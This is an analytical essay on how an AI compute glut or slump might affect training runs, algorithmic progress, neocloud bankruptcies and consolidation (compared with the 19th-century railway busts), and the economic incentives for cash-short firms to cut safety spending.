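A developer could get about 19 months' worth of growth in the time it takes to lease the clusters and connect them. But if the slump also stops everyone from buying chips for two years, the lead disappears. On the old trend of 2.5 times a year, the largest run would have grown 6.25 times over those two years. In the slump it would grow 4.3 times and then stop, ending the period 31% below the trend.

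The 3%, the 20% and the half are guesses, since labs don't publish these figures. The table shows what happens when one or two of the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Immediate growth of largest run | Equivalent time on trend | Position after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4.3 times | 19 months | 31% below trend |
| Largest run already uses 10% | 2 times | 9 months | 68% below |
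| Slump frees 10%, a quarter usable | 1.8 times | 8 months | 71% below |
| Slump frees 40%, three-quarters usable | 11 times | 31 months | 76% above |
| Trend is a doubling every 7 months | 4.3 times | 15 months | 60% below |
| Buying continues at last year's level | 4.3 times | 19 months | 53% above |

The seven-month doubling is Second Thoughts' estimate for installed capacity in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Compute for the largest training runs grew faster, by four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the jump in the example equals only about one year of growth.

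The last row of the table matters most, because a complete halt in buying is an extreme assumption. When compute grows 2.5 times a year, 60% of installed compute is less than a year old. Repeating last year's purchases for two years would therefore more than double the total, and a developer that kept its 13% share would be well ahead of the old trend. In this model, the largest run falls behind that trend after two years only if purchases fall more than about 63% below the previous year's level and stay there. That would be a very deep slump, but companies that buy chips on credit can't buy many if they can't borrow.

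A run 4.3 times as large is a real but not enormous improvement. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nearly 70 times as much compute to train GPT-4, released in 2023, as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers usually compare training runs on a logarithmic scale, because multiplying compute by the same factor tends to bring a similar gain each time. On that scale, 4.3 times is about a third of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

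Algorithms could easily matter more than the spare chips. A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, or rises ninefold in two years. Without the slump, effective compute would have grown 6.25 × 9 ≈ 56 times. With the slump's chip supply and normal research, it grows 4.3 × 9 ≈ 39 times. If the slump also slows research so that efficiency only triples over the two years, effective compute grows just 13 times. The lost research would cancel most of the gain from the spare chips.

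### Several hundred graphs

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. Heninger went through several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries, mostly on the cost and output of particular products, and the other with 21 case studies of technological progress. An example had to show steady progress, then a pause, then rapid progress back towards the old trend. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, had to have caused the pause, and better inputs had to have driven the catch-up. Heninger concluded that there were no such examples.

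The closest case was the land speed record. Drivers kept breaking it until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry away from it. They broke it again in 1947 but didn't improve it much until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could hardly get one until after airlines began flying the Boeing 707 in 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite get back to the pre-war trend before progress paused again. Heninger notes that few people put much money into very fast cars. With more at stake, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

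The graph for optical fibre had the most convincing shape, with progress stopping and then catching up completely. Nobody had banned or abandoned the work, but the next generation of cable needed three separate improvements at once, and these took engineers longer than usual. Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, during which industrial methods improved a great deal. There was no good data on the cost of making drinks, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden fall in price.

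Readers suggested warships, which international treaties had restricted between the world wars. Tonnage figures seemed to show the American navy catching up afterwards, but Heninger learned that the data had serious errors. The United States would also have built many ships during World War II even without the earlier treaties.

Heninger offered three explanations for the lack of examples. The first, that governments rarely lift a ban completely, doesn't apply to a glut because nobody has banned anything. The other two are that a pause scares away investors and skilled people, and that it reduces demand for the technology's inputs, so the inputs improve more slowly. A slump would have both effects, so it could delay better chips, though it couldn't remove the ones companies had already installed.

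A reader of the study objected that AI may differ from most technologies, where progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself. In AI, the reader argued, the bottleneck "might be compute", which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. This is a good objection, because AI developers have often improved a model just by training a larger version for longer, whereas a more powerful engine doesn't make a car fast until someone has redesigned the car. But the objection weakens the comparison with racing cars more than it supports the idea that a glut would cause a jump in capabilities, because developers also spend heavily on research to make those larger runs work.

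AI itself may be a better example than any of Heninger's graphs. In 2012 researchers used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, an image-recognition program that beat its rivals by a wide margin and set off the boom in neural networks. Gamers had paid for the development of those chips. Second Thoughts describes a larger example. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and could switch production to AI chips. By spring 2026 developers had used up much of that slack, and AI companies were limiting how much customers could use their products.

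An overhang can speed up AI, but with AlexNet and ChatGPT, the chips and the money arrived together. When people saw what those systems could do, investors paid for more hardware and more researchers. In a slump, chips become available because investors have withdrawn some of their money.

### Catching up or carrying on

Suppose a lab stops making its training runs larger for two years and then starts again. It might quickly catch up to where it would have been without the pause, or it might continue at its old pace, two years behind. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman thinks the result would be somewhere between these two extremes.

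Stein-Perlman approaches the question by asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with as much compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, four years of research multiply it by 81, so the 2018 model would have been far weaker. Its developers would also have had no experience with runs close to that size. Stein-Perlman argues that a training run of 10²⁸ operations should go better if the lab did one of 10²⁷ the year before.

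This applies to a developer that suddenly has four times as many chips. A run of 10²⁸ operations would keep a million H200s like those in the earlier examples busy for about 290 days. Even with low rents, a lab would still have to deal with crashes in a run of that size and work out which training data to use. A lab that has never done a run even a quarter as large might waste much of its cheap compute.

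A successful model also helps a lab build the next one. It brings in revenue to pay for more compute, attracts researchers, produces useful data, and helps with the lab's own programming. Stein-Perlman takes these feedback loops as a reason to doubt that a paused lab could fully catch up. In a slump caused by weak demand, the loops would reverse, since falling revenue would make it harder to pay for experiments and keep researchers.

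Stein-Perlman mentions that a rapid fall in the price of compute could also let labs scale up quickly, but focuses on pauses instead. As with pauses, the effect on capabilities would depend on how well a lab could use the extra compute. A lab that had already planned a larger run but could not get the chips could turn almost any amount of compute into capability, while a lab still struggling with its current run would gain little from one much larger than any before it.

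The speed of a jump matters even if AI ends up no more capable than it would have been. If two years' progress comes all at once, researchers have less time to study each new model before the next one arrives. Stein-Perlman thinks time is especially valuable when models are close to being very dangerous, because researchers then have better models to study and understand the problem better.

### What a slump takes away

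When compute rents fall, a lab can do more research if its compute budget falls by a smaller percentage. If rents halve, a lab whose budget falls by 20% can afford 60% more compute, while one whose budget falls by 60% can afford 20% less. A glut is therefore most likely to speed up AI progress when builders have ordered too many chips but customers are still spending more every year. If the glut is caused by a shortage of paying customers, labs and their investors have less money just as chips become cheap.

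Labs with long contracts don't save much when rents fall, but they may have spare machines. If customers of the lab in Amodei's example cut their usage by half, the lab can move a quarter of its machines to research, which then has 50% more compute. This may be the easiest surplus to turn into a stronger model, because the machines are already in good clusters and the lab has people who know how to use them. The lab can keep using the machines this way only as long as it can pay for them.

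Transformer describes two possible results of a crash. Companies with enough money and conviction could buy compute at a small fraction of its original price and accelerate their research. Or the crash could scare off the larger group of investors who expect an ordinary return, and AGI would take longer than most forecasts assume. Both could happen at once, with one or two rich companies speeding up while the rest of the industry slows down. The capabilities of the best available model would depend mostly on the rich companies, at least for the first year or two.

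After that, the lack of new building begins to matter. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would reduce investment in better chips, chip production, supporting infrastructure and research, and that fewer people would enter the field. Many of these steps have to happen in order, so reaching the same point could take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one. In a glut, some of the chips already exist, but the argument still applies to the next generation.

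Adding compute capacity takes years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and that Meta's planned Hyperion data centre has a lead time of four to five years. If companies cancelled projects like these in 2027, AI developers might not notice the missing compute until 2029 or later. They could have a surplus of compute, and perhaps a jump in capabilities, followed by a shortage that slowed them down when demand recovered.

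Research on start-ups supports the idea that a bust reduces adventurous work. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, in *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013), compared American start-ups that received their first venture capital in busy and quiet markets. Those funded in busy markets were less likely to reach the stock market, but those that did were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that plentiful money lets investors try riskier and more original ideas. Sabrina Howell, Josh Lerner, Nanda and Richard Townsend (2020) studied four decades of American patents and found that, in recessions, companies with venture capital produced patents that were less original, less widely cited and less closely tied to basic science.

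These studies cover the whole economy and mostly small companies, so they are weak evidence of how a laboratory with billions of dollars would behave. They are more relevant to start-ups that might try something other than training a larger version of the usual model. Cheap compute would make those attempts cheaper, but investors would be less willing to fund them.

The dot-com crash had some benefits for innovation. Transformer reports that it left many skilled developers looking for work at lower salaries and made investors choosier. An AI slump could similarly let a well-funded lab hire experienced researchers from bankrupt competitors, and those researchers would bring ideas with them. But moving people between labs doesn't replace the researchers who leave the field or the students who choose another career.

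### More copies of the models that already exist

A lab can use spare compute to run more copies of a model it already has, without a new training run. Hardware that is poor for training can be good enough for this, as with Colossus 1. A lab with 100,000 spare H200s could run about 12,500 more copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, and each copy could work on many tasks at once.

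Worldwide, the effect would be modest. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, largely because of newer chips. If 20% of capacity were idle, using it would add a quarter to the capacity in use, less than two months of growth at that rate. But a single lab might get several times its previous capacity.

If the extra copies answer more customers' questions, more people have access to AI but the AI is no more capable. The lab can also use the copies to work harder on each question. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

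1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, doubling the number of attempts from 20 to 40 raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 64% to 87%. Repeated attempts work for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, or a program with good tests. They work much less well for business advice, where nobody can easily tell which of the 40 answers is right. The model may also make the same mistake every time, and then more attempts don't help.

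Agents that do AI research are the main reason to take this kind of jump seriously. They could raise algorithmic efficiency, which a slump in human research would hold back, and every gain would apply to all the lab's other chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI took over AI research completely, the resulting feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and greatly speed up progress. Forethought noted in March 2025 that AI systems still struggled with long or poorly defined tasks, but they have improved quickly since. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time.

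Even very good agents need compute for experiments. If a lab uses all its spare GPUs to run agents, the agents will produce plenty of ideas but wait a long time to test them. Some experiments also can't start until others finish. In 2010, Sandberg made a similar point about human researchers, guessing that 10,000 working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 working for ten.

Whether the feedback loop keeps accelerating depends on how much each round of research achieves. Suppose agents do all the research, and each doubling of cumulative research raises algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 2ʳ. Better algorithms let the lab run more agents on the same chips, so research speeds up. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the next two take about 5.3 and 4.8 months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35%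 longer than the one before, so if the first takes six months, the next two take about eight and eleven months.

Spare compute doesn't change r in this model. A lab that doubled its chips, and used them for both agents and experiments, would at best halve these times. With r at 1.2, efficiency would double after three months, then again after another 2.7 months. With r at 0.7, the lab would get a burst of faster progress, then slow down again. A glut could make an intelligence explosion arrive sooner or run faster, but it couldn't start one if research was getting harder too quickly.

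*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* raises a stronger concern about investment itself. In its model, if human-level AI arrives soon, increasing investment beforehand can greatly raise the maximum speed of the takeoff, because developers can run more AI researchers at the start. An overbuild is such an increase, and it would have this effect even if the investors lost all their money. The effect depends on how many working chips are available when agents become able to do the research on their own. If that happens during the first year or two of a glut, while the chips are still good and a lab can afford to run them, the old argument about overhang would apply much more strongly than the arithmetic of one larger training run suggests.

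## Which firms survive and who buys the rest

When a data centre's owner runs out of money, someone else usually gets the machines. Who that is, and how little they pay, depends mostly on who still has cash.

### Fire sales

The companies that could make the best use of a specialised asset are usually in the same business as its owner. Shleifer and Vishny (1992) pointed out in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* that these companies are therefore likely to be in trouble at the same time as the owner. If they can't bid, the asset sells for less than it would be worth in its best use, which economists call a fire sale. Shleifer and Vishny count this as a hidden cost of borrowing, since a company with heavy debts may have to sell at such a time.

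Suppose a failed neocloud's cluster would be worth $100 million to another neocloud, $80 million to a hyperscaler and $30 million to a bank, which would have to hire someone to run it. In a normal auction, the other neocloud wins by paying slightly more than $80 million. If no neocloud can raise more than $20 million, the hyperscaler wins and pays only slightly more than $30 million, a drop of more than 60% for the same chips. A second hyperscaler with the same needs would push the price back up to about $80 million.

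Todd Pulvino tested the theory on sales of used aircraft. Airlines short of money sold at an average discount of about 15%, and bankrupt ones at 25% to 35%. AQR's *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?*, which summarises a study of 467 sales, adds that in recessions banks and leasing companies paid 30% less than the average market price, about twice the discount that other airlines got.

*Decomposing Fire Sale Discounts* (Franks, Seth and colleagues, 2021) found that distressed airlines skimp on maintenance, and that the poorer condition of their aircraft explains half of the fire-sale discount. It found no evidence that the aircraft went to less productive users, so a fire sale may hurt the seller's lenders much more than it hurts the economy. A neocloud short of cash could similarly put off replacing failed GPUs and cables, and buyers would pay less for the cluster.

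AI differs from the airline business because some of the natural buyers have other sources of income. Amazon would still earn money from retail, and Google from advertising, during an AI slump. But the hyperscalers also own most of the world's GPUs, and in a glut they may already have too many. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects them to want the sites instead. Feeley argues that most of what lenders recover will come from working power connections, which investment-grade companies will buy at a discount.

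### Britain's railways after 1845

British investors put about £44 million into building railways in 1847, when the national government's budget was about £50 million (Odlyzko 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). Railway construction was 6.7% of GDP that year (Campbell and Turner 2015, *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*). The $750 billion that four American companies are spending in 2026 is a little over 2% of American GDP.

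The new lines cost more to build and earned less than promoters had told investors to expect. The promoters had forecast construction costs of about £20,000 a mile and revenue of £2,000 a mile. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, finds that costs were 50% to 100% higher, and that most of the new lines earned only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Revenue before running costs was therefore about 4% of the investment instead of 10%. Campbell and Turner report that railway shares fell 66% from their peak by April 1850, and that dividends fell from 7.0% of the invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850. Charlotte Brontë had put most of a small inheritance into one of these railways, and its shares fell from £120 to £20.

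The companies mostly finished the lines they had started. They had already spent so much, Odlyzko explains, that completing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for nothing. Almost all the completed lines were used, so passengers got a network roughly three times as long, though its owners lost a great deal of money.

Established railways had joined in the building partly to defend themselves. Campbell and Turner compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off if none expanded, but each is worse off if it alone holds back. Campbell and Turner used timetables from 1843 and 1850 to work out which routes had competition, then asked what would have happened if the old companies had behaved differently. Those companies would have faced the most competition if they had done nothing, slightly less if they had merged without building,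 and the least if they had both merged and built, as they did. In 1850 the larger companies also earned higher returns on their capital, though full profit figures survive for only 17 companies.

Railway mergers began in earnest in 1844 and reached an early peak in 1846, according to *Railway Amalgamation and Combination*. One of them created the London and North Western, which by the end of 1850 had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England. Some large railways took over smaller companies' lines by guaranteeing those companies' shareholders a fixed dividend. When traffic on those lines fell short of expectations, the large railways had to pay the dividends from their other lines' earnings. Google has taken a similar risk by promising conditional support for the rent on some of Anthropic's data centres.

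By 1850, within five years of the crash, 15 of Britain's 180 railway companies had 61% of the capital and 75% of the traffic revenue. By 1870 the top 15 had 80% and 83%. Yet the number of companies more than doubled between 1850 and 1870, because investors kept founding small ones. About 220 companies remained in 1914, and small ones survived until an act of Parliament in 1921 combined the network into four regional companies, as Tarran describes.

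### American railroads after 1893

The American railroads had borrowed much more, and many of them went bankrupt. In 1893 alone, courts took over more than 27,000 miles of line, according to *Railroad Reorganization* (Daggett, 1908). Bradstreet's, a business newspaper, reported that 24% of the country's mileage was in bankruptcy that December. *The Railroads*, an encyclopedia article, says the share reached a third by 1895.

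A judge would appoint a receiver to run a bankrupt railroad while its owners and lenders argued about who should bear the losses. Trains kept running because a railroad was worth far more in operation than as scrap iron. The lenders usually had to accept less interest or exchange their bonds for shares. Daggett thought this was fair, since the value they gave up was already lost.

J.P. Morgan and other bankers arranged many of these settlements. Morgan usually repaired the railroad's finances first, according to the historian E.G. Campbell, quoted in Lubben's *Railroad Receiverships and Modern Bankruptcy Theory* (2004). He then kept control by putting his own people on the board and setting up a voting trust, in which shareholders handed their votes to trustees for some years. He also encouraged the railroads under his influence to stop undercutting each other. Campbell's *The Reorganization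 of the American Railroad System, 1893–1900* (1968) describes the result as the first great transport combinations, controlled by a small group of bankers.

Most of the reorganisations were complete by 1899, and the railroads' gross earnings then rose by 77% in seven years. But many of the reorganised railroads later failed again. Lubben compared large railroads that had been through receivership before the First World War with others that had not. The first group was more than two and a half times as likely to fail after the war, and Morgan's involvement made little difference. The railroads that failed may simply have had worse routes. Lubben also blames the procedure, because judges could not force a dissenting group of lenders to accept a deeper cut, a power that modern American judges have.

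### Who has money in late 2026

The table compares the main companies' resources with what they have promised to spend. The figures come from different dates and don't measure quite the same things, so they give only a rough ranking.

| Company | Money coming in or on hand | Debt and planned spending |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | About $550 billion of operating cash in financial years ending in 2025 | About $750 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 |
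| Nvidia | $60.6 billion of cash and securities in October 2025 | About $8.5 billion of debt at that date |
| SpaceX | About $26 billion a year in rent from Anthropic and Google, plus rocket launches and Starlink | $40 billion borrowed for GPUs |
| Anthropic | Sales of more than $25 billion a year by spring 2026, rising fast | $70.7 billion of purchases and leases due within a year |
| OpenAI | Trying to raise $20 billion in December 2026 | About $1.4 trillion over eight years, by Altman's count in November 2025 |
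| CoreWeave | $13 billion to $13.3 billion of revenue expected in 2026 | $37 billion to $39 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 |

Even the hyperscalers are probably spending more than their businesses bring in. If their operating cash flow grew by a quarter in 2026, it would reach about $690 billion, short of the $750 billion in spending. They can borrow the difference cheaply or stop ordering chips without going bankrupt. OpenAI's spending total is a year old and includes plans it may have changed since, but no plausible revision would let it cover that spending from its own sales soon.

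CoreWeave is losing money despite strong demand. Its chief executive told analysts in August that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", Fortune (2026) reported. In the third quarter, its revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, but it lost $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Interest was $846 million, or 23% of revenue. One analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business", according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026).

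Smaller neoclouds have fewer choices. Nebius, one of the better known, took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi in October, according to *Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Investors were buying hardly any risky bonds at the time. The loan makes sense if the bond market reopens within the year, but could be very dangerous if it doesn't.

Musk wrote that month that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds, and contrasted them with SpaceX, which has an investment-grade credit rating. Feeley quotes these remarks as confirmation that the neoclouds will have to sell. But Musk would be one of the buyers, and SpaceX depends more on AI than he implied, because it collects large rents from Anthropic and Google.

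### Suppliers and customers as lenders

A company that can't borrow from a bank may still get money from its suppliers. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay, until 2032, for any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. In January 2026 Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares.

Such support costs Nvidia less than it seems to, because Nvidia keeps roughly 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making the chips. If CoreWeave spent the whole $2 billion on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would get the money back as revenue and would have spent about $600 million on making them. During a shortage, the deal would also cost Nvidia the chance to sell the same chips to someone else for cash. In a glut there might be no other buyer, so Nvidia would have even more reason to support its weak customers, although each rescue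 would add chips to a market that already had too many.

This can continue only while the supplier is rich. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to its customers in the telecom boom and lost billions when they failed. Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave would also become expensive just when few other customers wanted the capacity and Nvidia's own sales were falling. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asks how many young cloud companies Nvidia can support.

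CoreWeave's customers have become important lenders too. They paid $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter, more than the company's operating cash flow, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). CoreWeave was still $7.5 billion short after paying for equipment. As late as August it could raise money without pledging equipment, and The Energy Mag reported that it had raised more than $10 billion that way.

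An advance payment works like a loan that the neocloud repays in computing. The neocloud gets cash now but will receive less from the customer later, when it still has to cover electricity and interest. The customer also gains a strong reason to keep the neocloud in business. Meta can make such a payment to CoreWeave, but a neocloud that rents to 50 startups has no customer large enough to do so. The size of a neocloud's customers may therefore matter more to its survival than how well it runs its machines.

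### Mergers and rescues in 2025 and 2026

The clearest rescue so far is SpaceX's purchase of xAI, another Musk company, in early 2026, when xAI was spending far more than it earned. The lab still exists, but SpaceX can decide to rent out its GPUs if that would earn more, as with Colossus 1.

In July 2025 CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares for Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that rents it data-centre space. CoreWeave said the merger would save it more than $10 billion in future rent. Core Scientific's shareholders would have exchanged their shares in the landlord for shares in its tenant, and they voted the offer down that October.

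Other buyers have licensed a company's technology and hired some of its staff without buying the company itself. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which makes AI tools for programmers, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. A few days later Cognition, a competitor, bought the rest of Windsurf. In December Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip designer Groq for about $20 billion.

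These deals were not fire sales. Groq's investors had valued the company at $6.9 billion three months earlier. But the same kind of deal would work well in a slump, because a buyer can get the people and the technology without taking on the debts and leases or going through a full merger review.

### A neocloud goes bankrupt

American bankruptcy law offers a failing company two main routes. Under Chapter 11 it keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts or looks for a buyer. Under Chapter 7 it closes, and a trustee sells what is left. McDonald, an expert quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026), reassures customers that "the assets don't go away", although someone may buy them and change the prices. That is probably right about the machines, but it is less certain that a particular customer will keep access to them.

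Filing for bankruptcy immediately stops most lenders from seizing a firm's assets without the judge's permission. A lender with a claim on the GPUs can ask for that permission, arguing that the chips lose value every month. If a GPU is useful for five years, a one-year bankruptcy uses up a fifth of its life. The American railroads could spend years in bankruptcy because their track would still be useful afterward.

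CoreWeave keeps many of its GPUs and customer contracts in subsidiaries that have their own loans. If only the parent went bankrupt, those lenders could let the subsidiaries keep operating as long as the customers paid. If a subsidiary defaulted, its lenders could try to sell it whole, which would usually bring in more than selling only its used servers.

Core Scientific filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in December 2022, after the price of bitcoin collapsed. It gave one lender more than 27,000 mining machines to settle $38.6 million of debt, or about $1,400 a machine, but held on to its sites and kept mining. It left bankruptcy in January 2024, and 18 months later CoreWeave made its $9 billion offer. This is only one case, but it fits Feeley's view that the power connection is the part worth having.

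Next the company decides which contracts to keep, subject to the judge's approval. Take a subsidiary that has 20,000 GPUs, a $600 million loan and a customer who has promised to pay $5 an hour for two more years. If running a GPU costs 50 cents an hour, the contract brings in

20,000 × 8,760 × 2 × ($5.00 − $0.50) ≈ $1.58 billion.

At a market rent of $2, the same GPUs would bring in only $526 million, not enough to repay the loan. The contract therefore matters more to the lenders than the chips do. The customer would want to leave, but American law generally doesn't let it cancel just because the neocloud has gone bankrupt. The customer could leave if the neocloud stopped providing the service.

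In a shortage, a bankrupt neocloud would instead want to drop customers with old, cheap contracts and rent the GPUs to someone else. In January 2023, Core Scientific got permission to switch off more than 37,000 machines it was hosting for Celsius, a bankrupt cryptocurrency lender, in a dispute over unpaid power costs.

A customer who has paid in advance is in a weaker position. If the neocloud keeps the contract or a buyer takes it over, whichever company holds it normally has to honour the prepayment. If the neocloud drops the contract, the customer usually becomes an unsecured creditor and may get back only a few cents on the dollar. Landlords can also lose heavily, because the law limits their claim for a broken lease to between one and three years' rent, and many of CoreWeave's leases run for more than ten years.

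Finally, the company may sell its assets free of most old debts. Lenders can bid the debt they are owed instead of cash, so the lender in the example could bid $600 million for the GPUs. This helps prevent a fire sale, since a lender can refuse a very low offer and take the GPUs itself. It would then need to hire someone to run them, probably one of the companies that made the low offers.

### When the bankrupt company is a lab

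A frontier lab that rents its compute has few machines for creditors to seize. Its main assets are its staff, its customers and its models' weights (their trained parameters). The staff can quit at any time. The weights are a file that the lab owns and keeps secret, so it could sell them much as it would a patent or a recipe. A lender with a claim on all the lab's property could also bid for the weights. The buyer might need only a few servers to run the model, and it wouldn't have to employ anyone who had trained it or tested it for dangerous abilities.

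User data has some protection in bankruptcy. If a company's privacy policy promises not to pass on personal information, the company needs a judge's approval to sell it against that promise, and the court normally appoints an independent ombudsman to advise on the sale. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, it held data on about 15 million people, and many American states objected to a sale without customers' consent. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, eventually bought the business for $305 million and agreed to keep to the existing privacy policies. Conversations with a chatbot can be as private as genetic data, and a lab's business customers may also have contracts that forbid the use of their data for training.

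A lab's safety commitments would be much easier to lose. A published policy of testing models before release binds a lab's managers only to the extent that they choose to follow it or a law or contract requires them to. A company that bought only the weights would not inherit the policy. A buyer of the whole lab would inherit it but could then rewrite it. The same applies to a charter that requires directors to consider the public benefit, because the charter belongs to the company and isn't transferred with the weights.

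Laws about frontier models would still apply to a buyer that met their conditions, and the American government can block a foreign buyer on national-security grounds. It would be harder to stop an American buyer from publishing the weights, and no later owner could undo the release. The 23andMe case suggests that officials can win promises from a buyer if they intervene early enough and the public cares. But those officials could rely on a privacy policy and state privacy laws, and the equivalent protections for AI safety are weaker.

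A lab could prepare for this while it was still financially healthy. For example, it might write testing and security conditions into its cloud contracts, which a buyer would need to keep serving the model. Lenders would probably charge more for accepting restrictions on a future sale.

### Fewer labs, or more

Large companies have reasons to rescue a lab before it reaches bankruptcy court. Microsoft owns a big stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic. All three also sell compute to labs, so if a lab failed they would lose a customer as well as an investment. The simplest rescue is to forgive some of the lab's promised compute purchases in return for more shares. The lab survives under its own name, but with much less freedom to disagree with the company that supplies its compute.

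Competition authorities could object to an outright purchase. Under American merger guidelines, a buyer can defend a deal by showing that the target is about to fail, can't recover through Chapter 11 and has searched for a less harmful buyer without finding one. If the target were a lab with excellent models and debts it couldn't repay, the buyer would struggle to show that Chapter 11 wouldn't work, because bankruptcy could remove the debts. An independent lab therefore has a real chance of surviving its investors' losses, as the reorganised railroads did.

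New companies would also benefit. A buyer that gets a cluster at a fraction of its cost can rent it out cheaply, and researchers from failed labs would be looking for work. Some would start companies, and a few of those might become serious competitors. But the best clusters would probably go to the few companies that can pay for a whole site at once. A new lab renting from one of them could lose its cheap compute as soon as demand recovered.

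These outcomes can happen together, as they did with the British railways. The number of companies more than doubled between 1850 and 1870, while the largest 15 increased their share of nearly everything. An AI bust could leave hundreds of small developers working with cheap GPUs and open-weight models, and only three or four companies able to train the most capable models. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic would be among those few depends heavily on timing. If revenue falls short after they have committed to their largest purchases, they will need rescuing, and only the hyperscalers are obviously rich enough to do it.

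## What firms short of money do about safety

A company can run short of cash a year or more before a richer company buys it or a bankruptcy court takes charge. In that time, its managers have to decide what to stop paying for. Safety work is easy to cut, because a firm can often skip some of it for months before anything goes wrong.

The simplest reason for a firm to cut safety spending is a lack of cash. Economists have also described several ways that debt or the threat of failure can make safety a bad investment for a firm's owners, even if they could raise the money.

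### Spending that helps only the lenders

Debt overhang can keep a firm from spending on safety, just as it kept the bakery's owner from buying a useful oven. Myers worked out the theory in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1976; journal version 1977).

Suppose a firm owes $100 million. In a year it will be worth $120 million if all goes well or $60 million if it has a serious accident, and the two are equally likely. A safety measure that costs the owners $10 million would raise the firm's value after an accident to $90 million.

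| Millions of dollars | No accident | Accident, without the measure | Accident, with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the firm | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| Lenders get | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Owners get | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The measure saves $30 million half the time, so it is worth $15 million on average, more than it costs. But the lenders get all of the savings, and the owners would end up $10 million poorer, so they refuse.

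If the firm owed $60 million or less, the owners would collect the whole gain and would pay for the measure. Once the debt passed $70 million, the measure would no longer be worthwhile to them.

The lenders could pay for the measure themselves and still gain $5 million. A single bank might do that, but if hundreds of investors hold the firm's bonds, each would rather let the others pay. Borrowing the $10 million wouldn't give the owners a reason to act, because they would have to repay it if there was no accident and would still get nothing if there was one.

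In this example, the measure at least protects the firm's value. If it protected only third parties whom the firm would never have to compensate, the lenders would have no more reason to pay for it than the owners do.

### Gambles, and damages a firm can't pay

Michael Jensen and William Meckling described a related problem, risk-shifting, in 1976. The owners of a firm close to failure have little left to lose, so they may favour a gamble that is bad for the firm as a whole.

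Suppose a firm owes $100 million and will be worth $90 million if it tests its new product properly. If it skips the tests and releases the product early, it has an even chance of being worth $140 million or $20 million, or $80 million on average. The owners get nothing if the firm tests, but have an even chance of getting $40 million if it doesn't. On average, skipping the tests gains the owners $20 million and loses the lenders $30 million.

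Debt may also change how firms compete. Brander and Lewis argued in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* that an indebted firm may expand more aggressively because its owners care mainly about the outcomes in which it survives.

Many firms near failure don't gamble, though. Managers may care more about their jobs and reputations than about the shareholders' last chance of a profit. Lenders watch for gambles and write loan conditions to prevent them. A firm that hopes to borrow again may also be careful in order to look financially sound.

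A firm may skimp on safety even if it has no debt, because it can't lose more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed firms and people who are "judgment proof", meaning they can't fully pay the damages they owe.

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm to outsiders, and a $4 million precaution would cut its probability from 10% to 3%. The precaution prevents $7 million of harm on average. But a firm with only $30 million can't lose more than $30 million, so the precaution saves it just

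(10% − 3%) × $30 million = $2.1 million.

The firm would need at least $57 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

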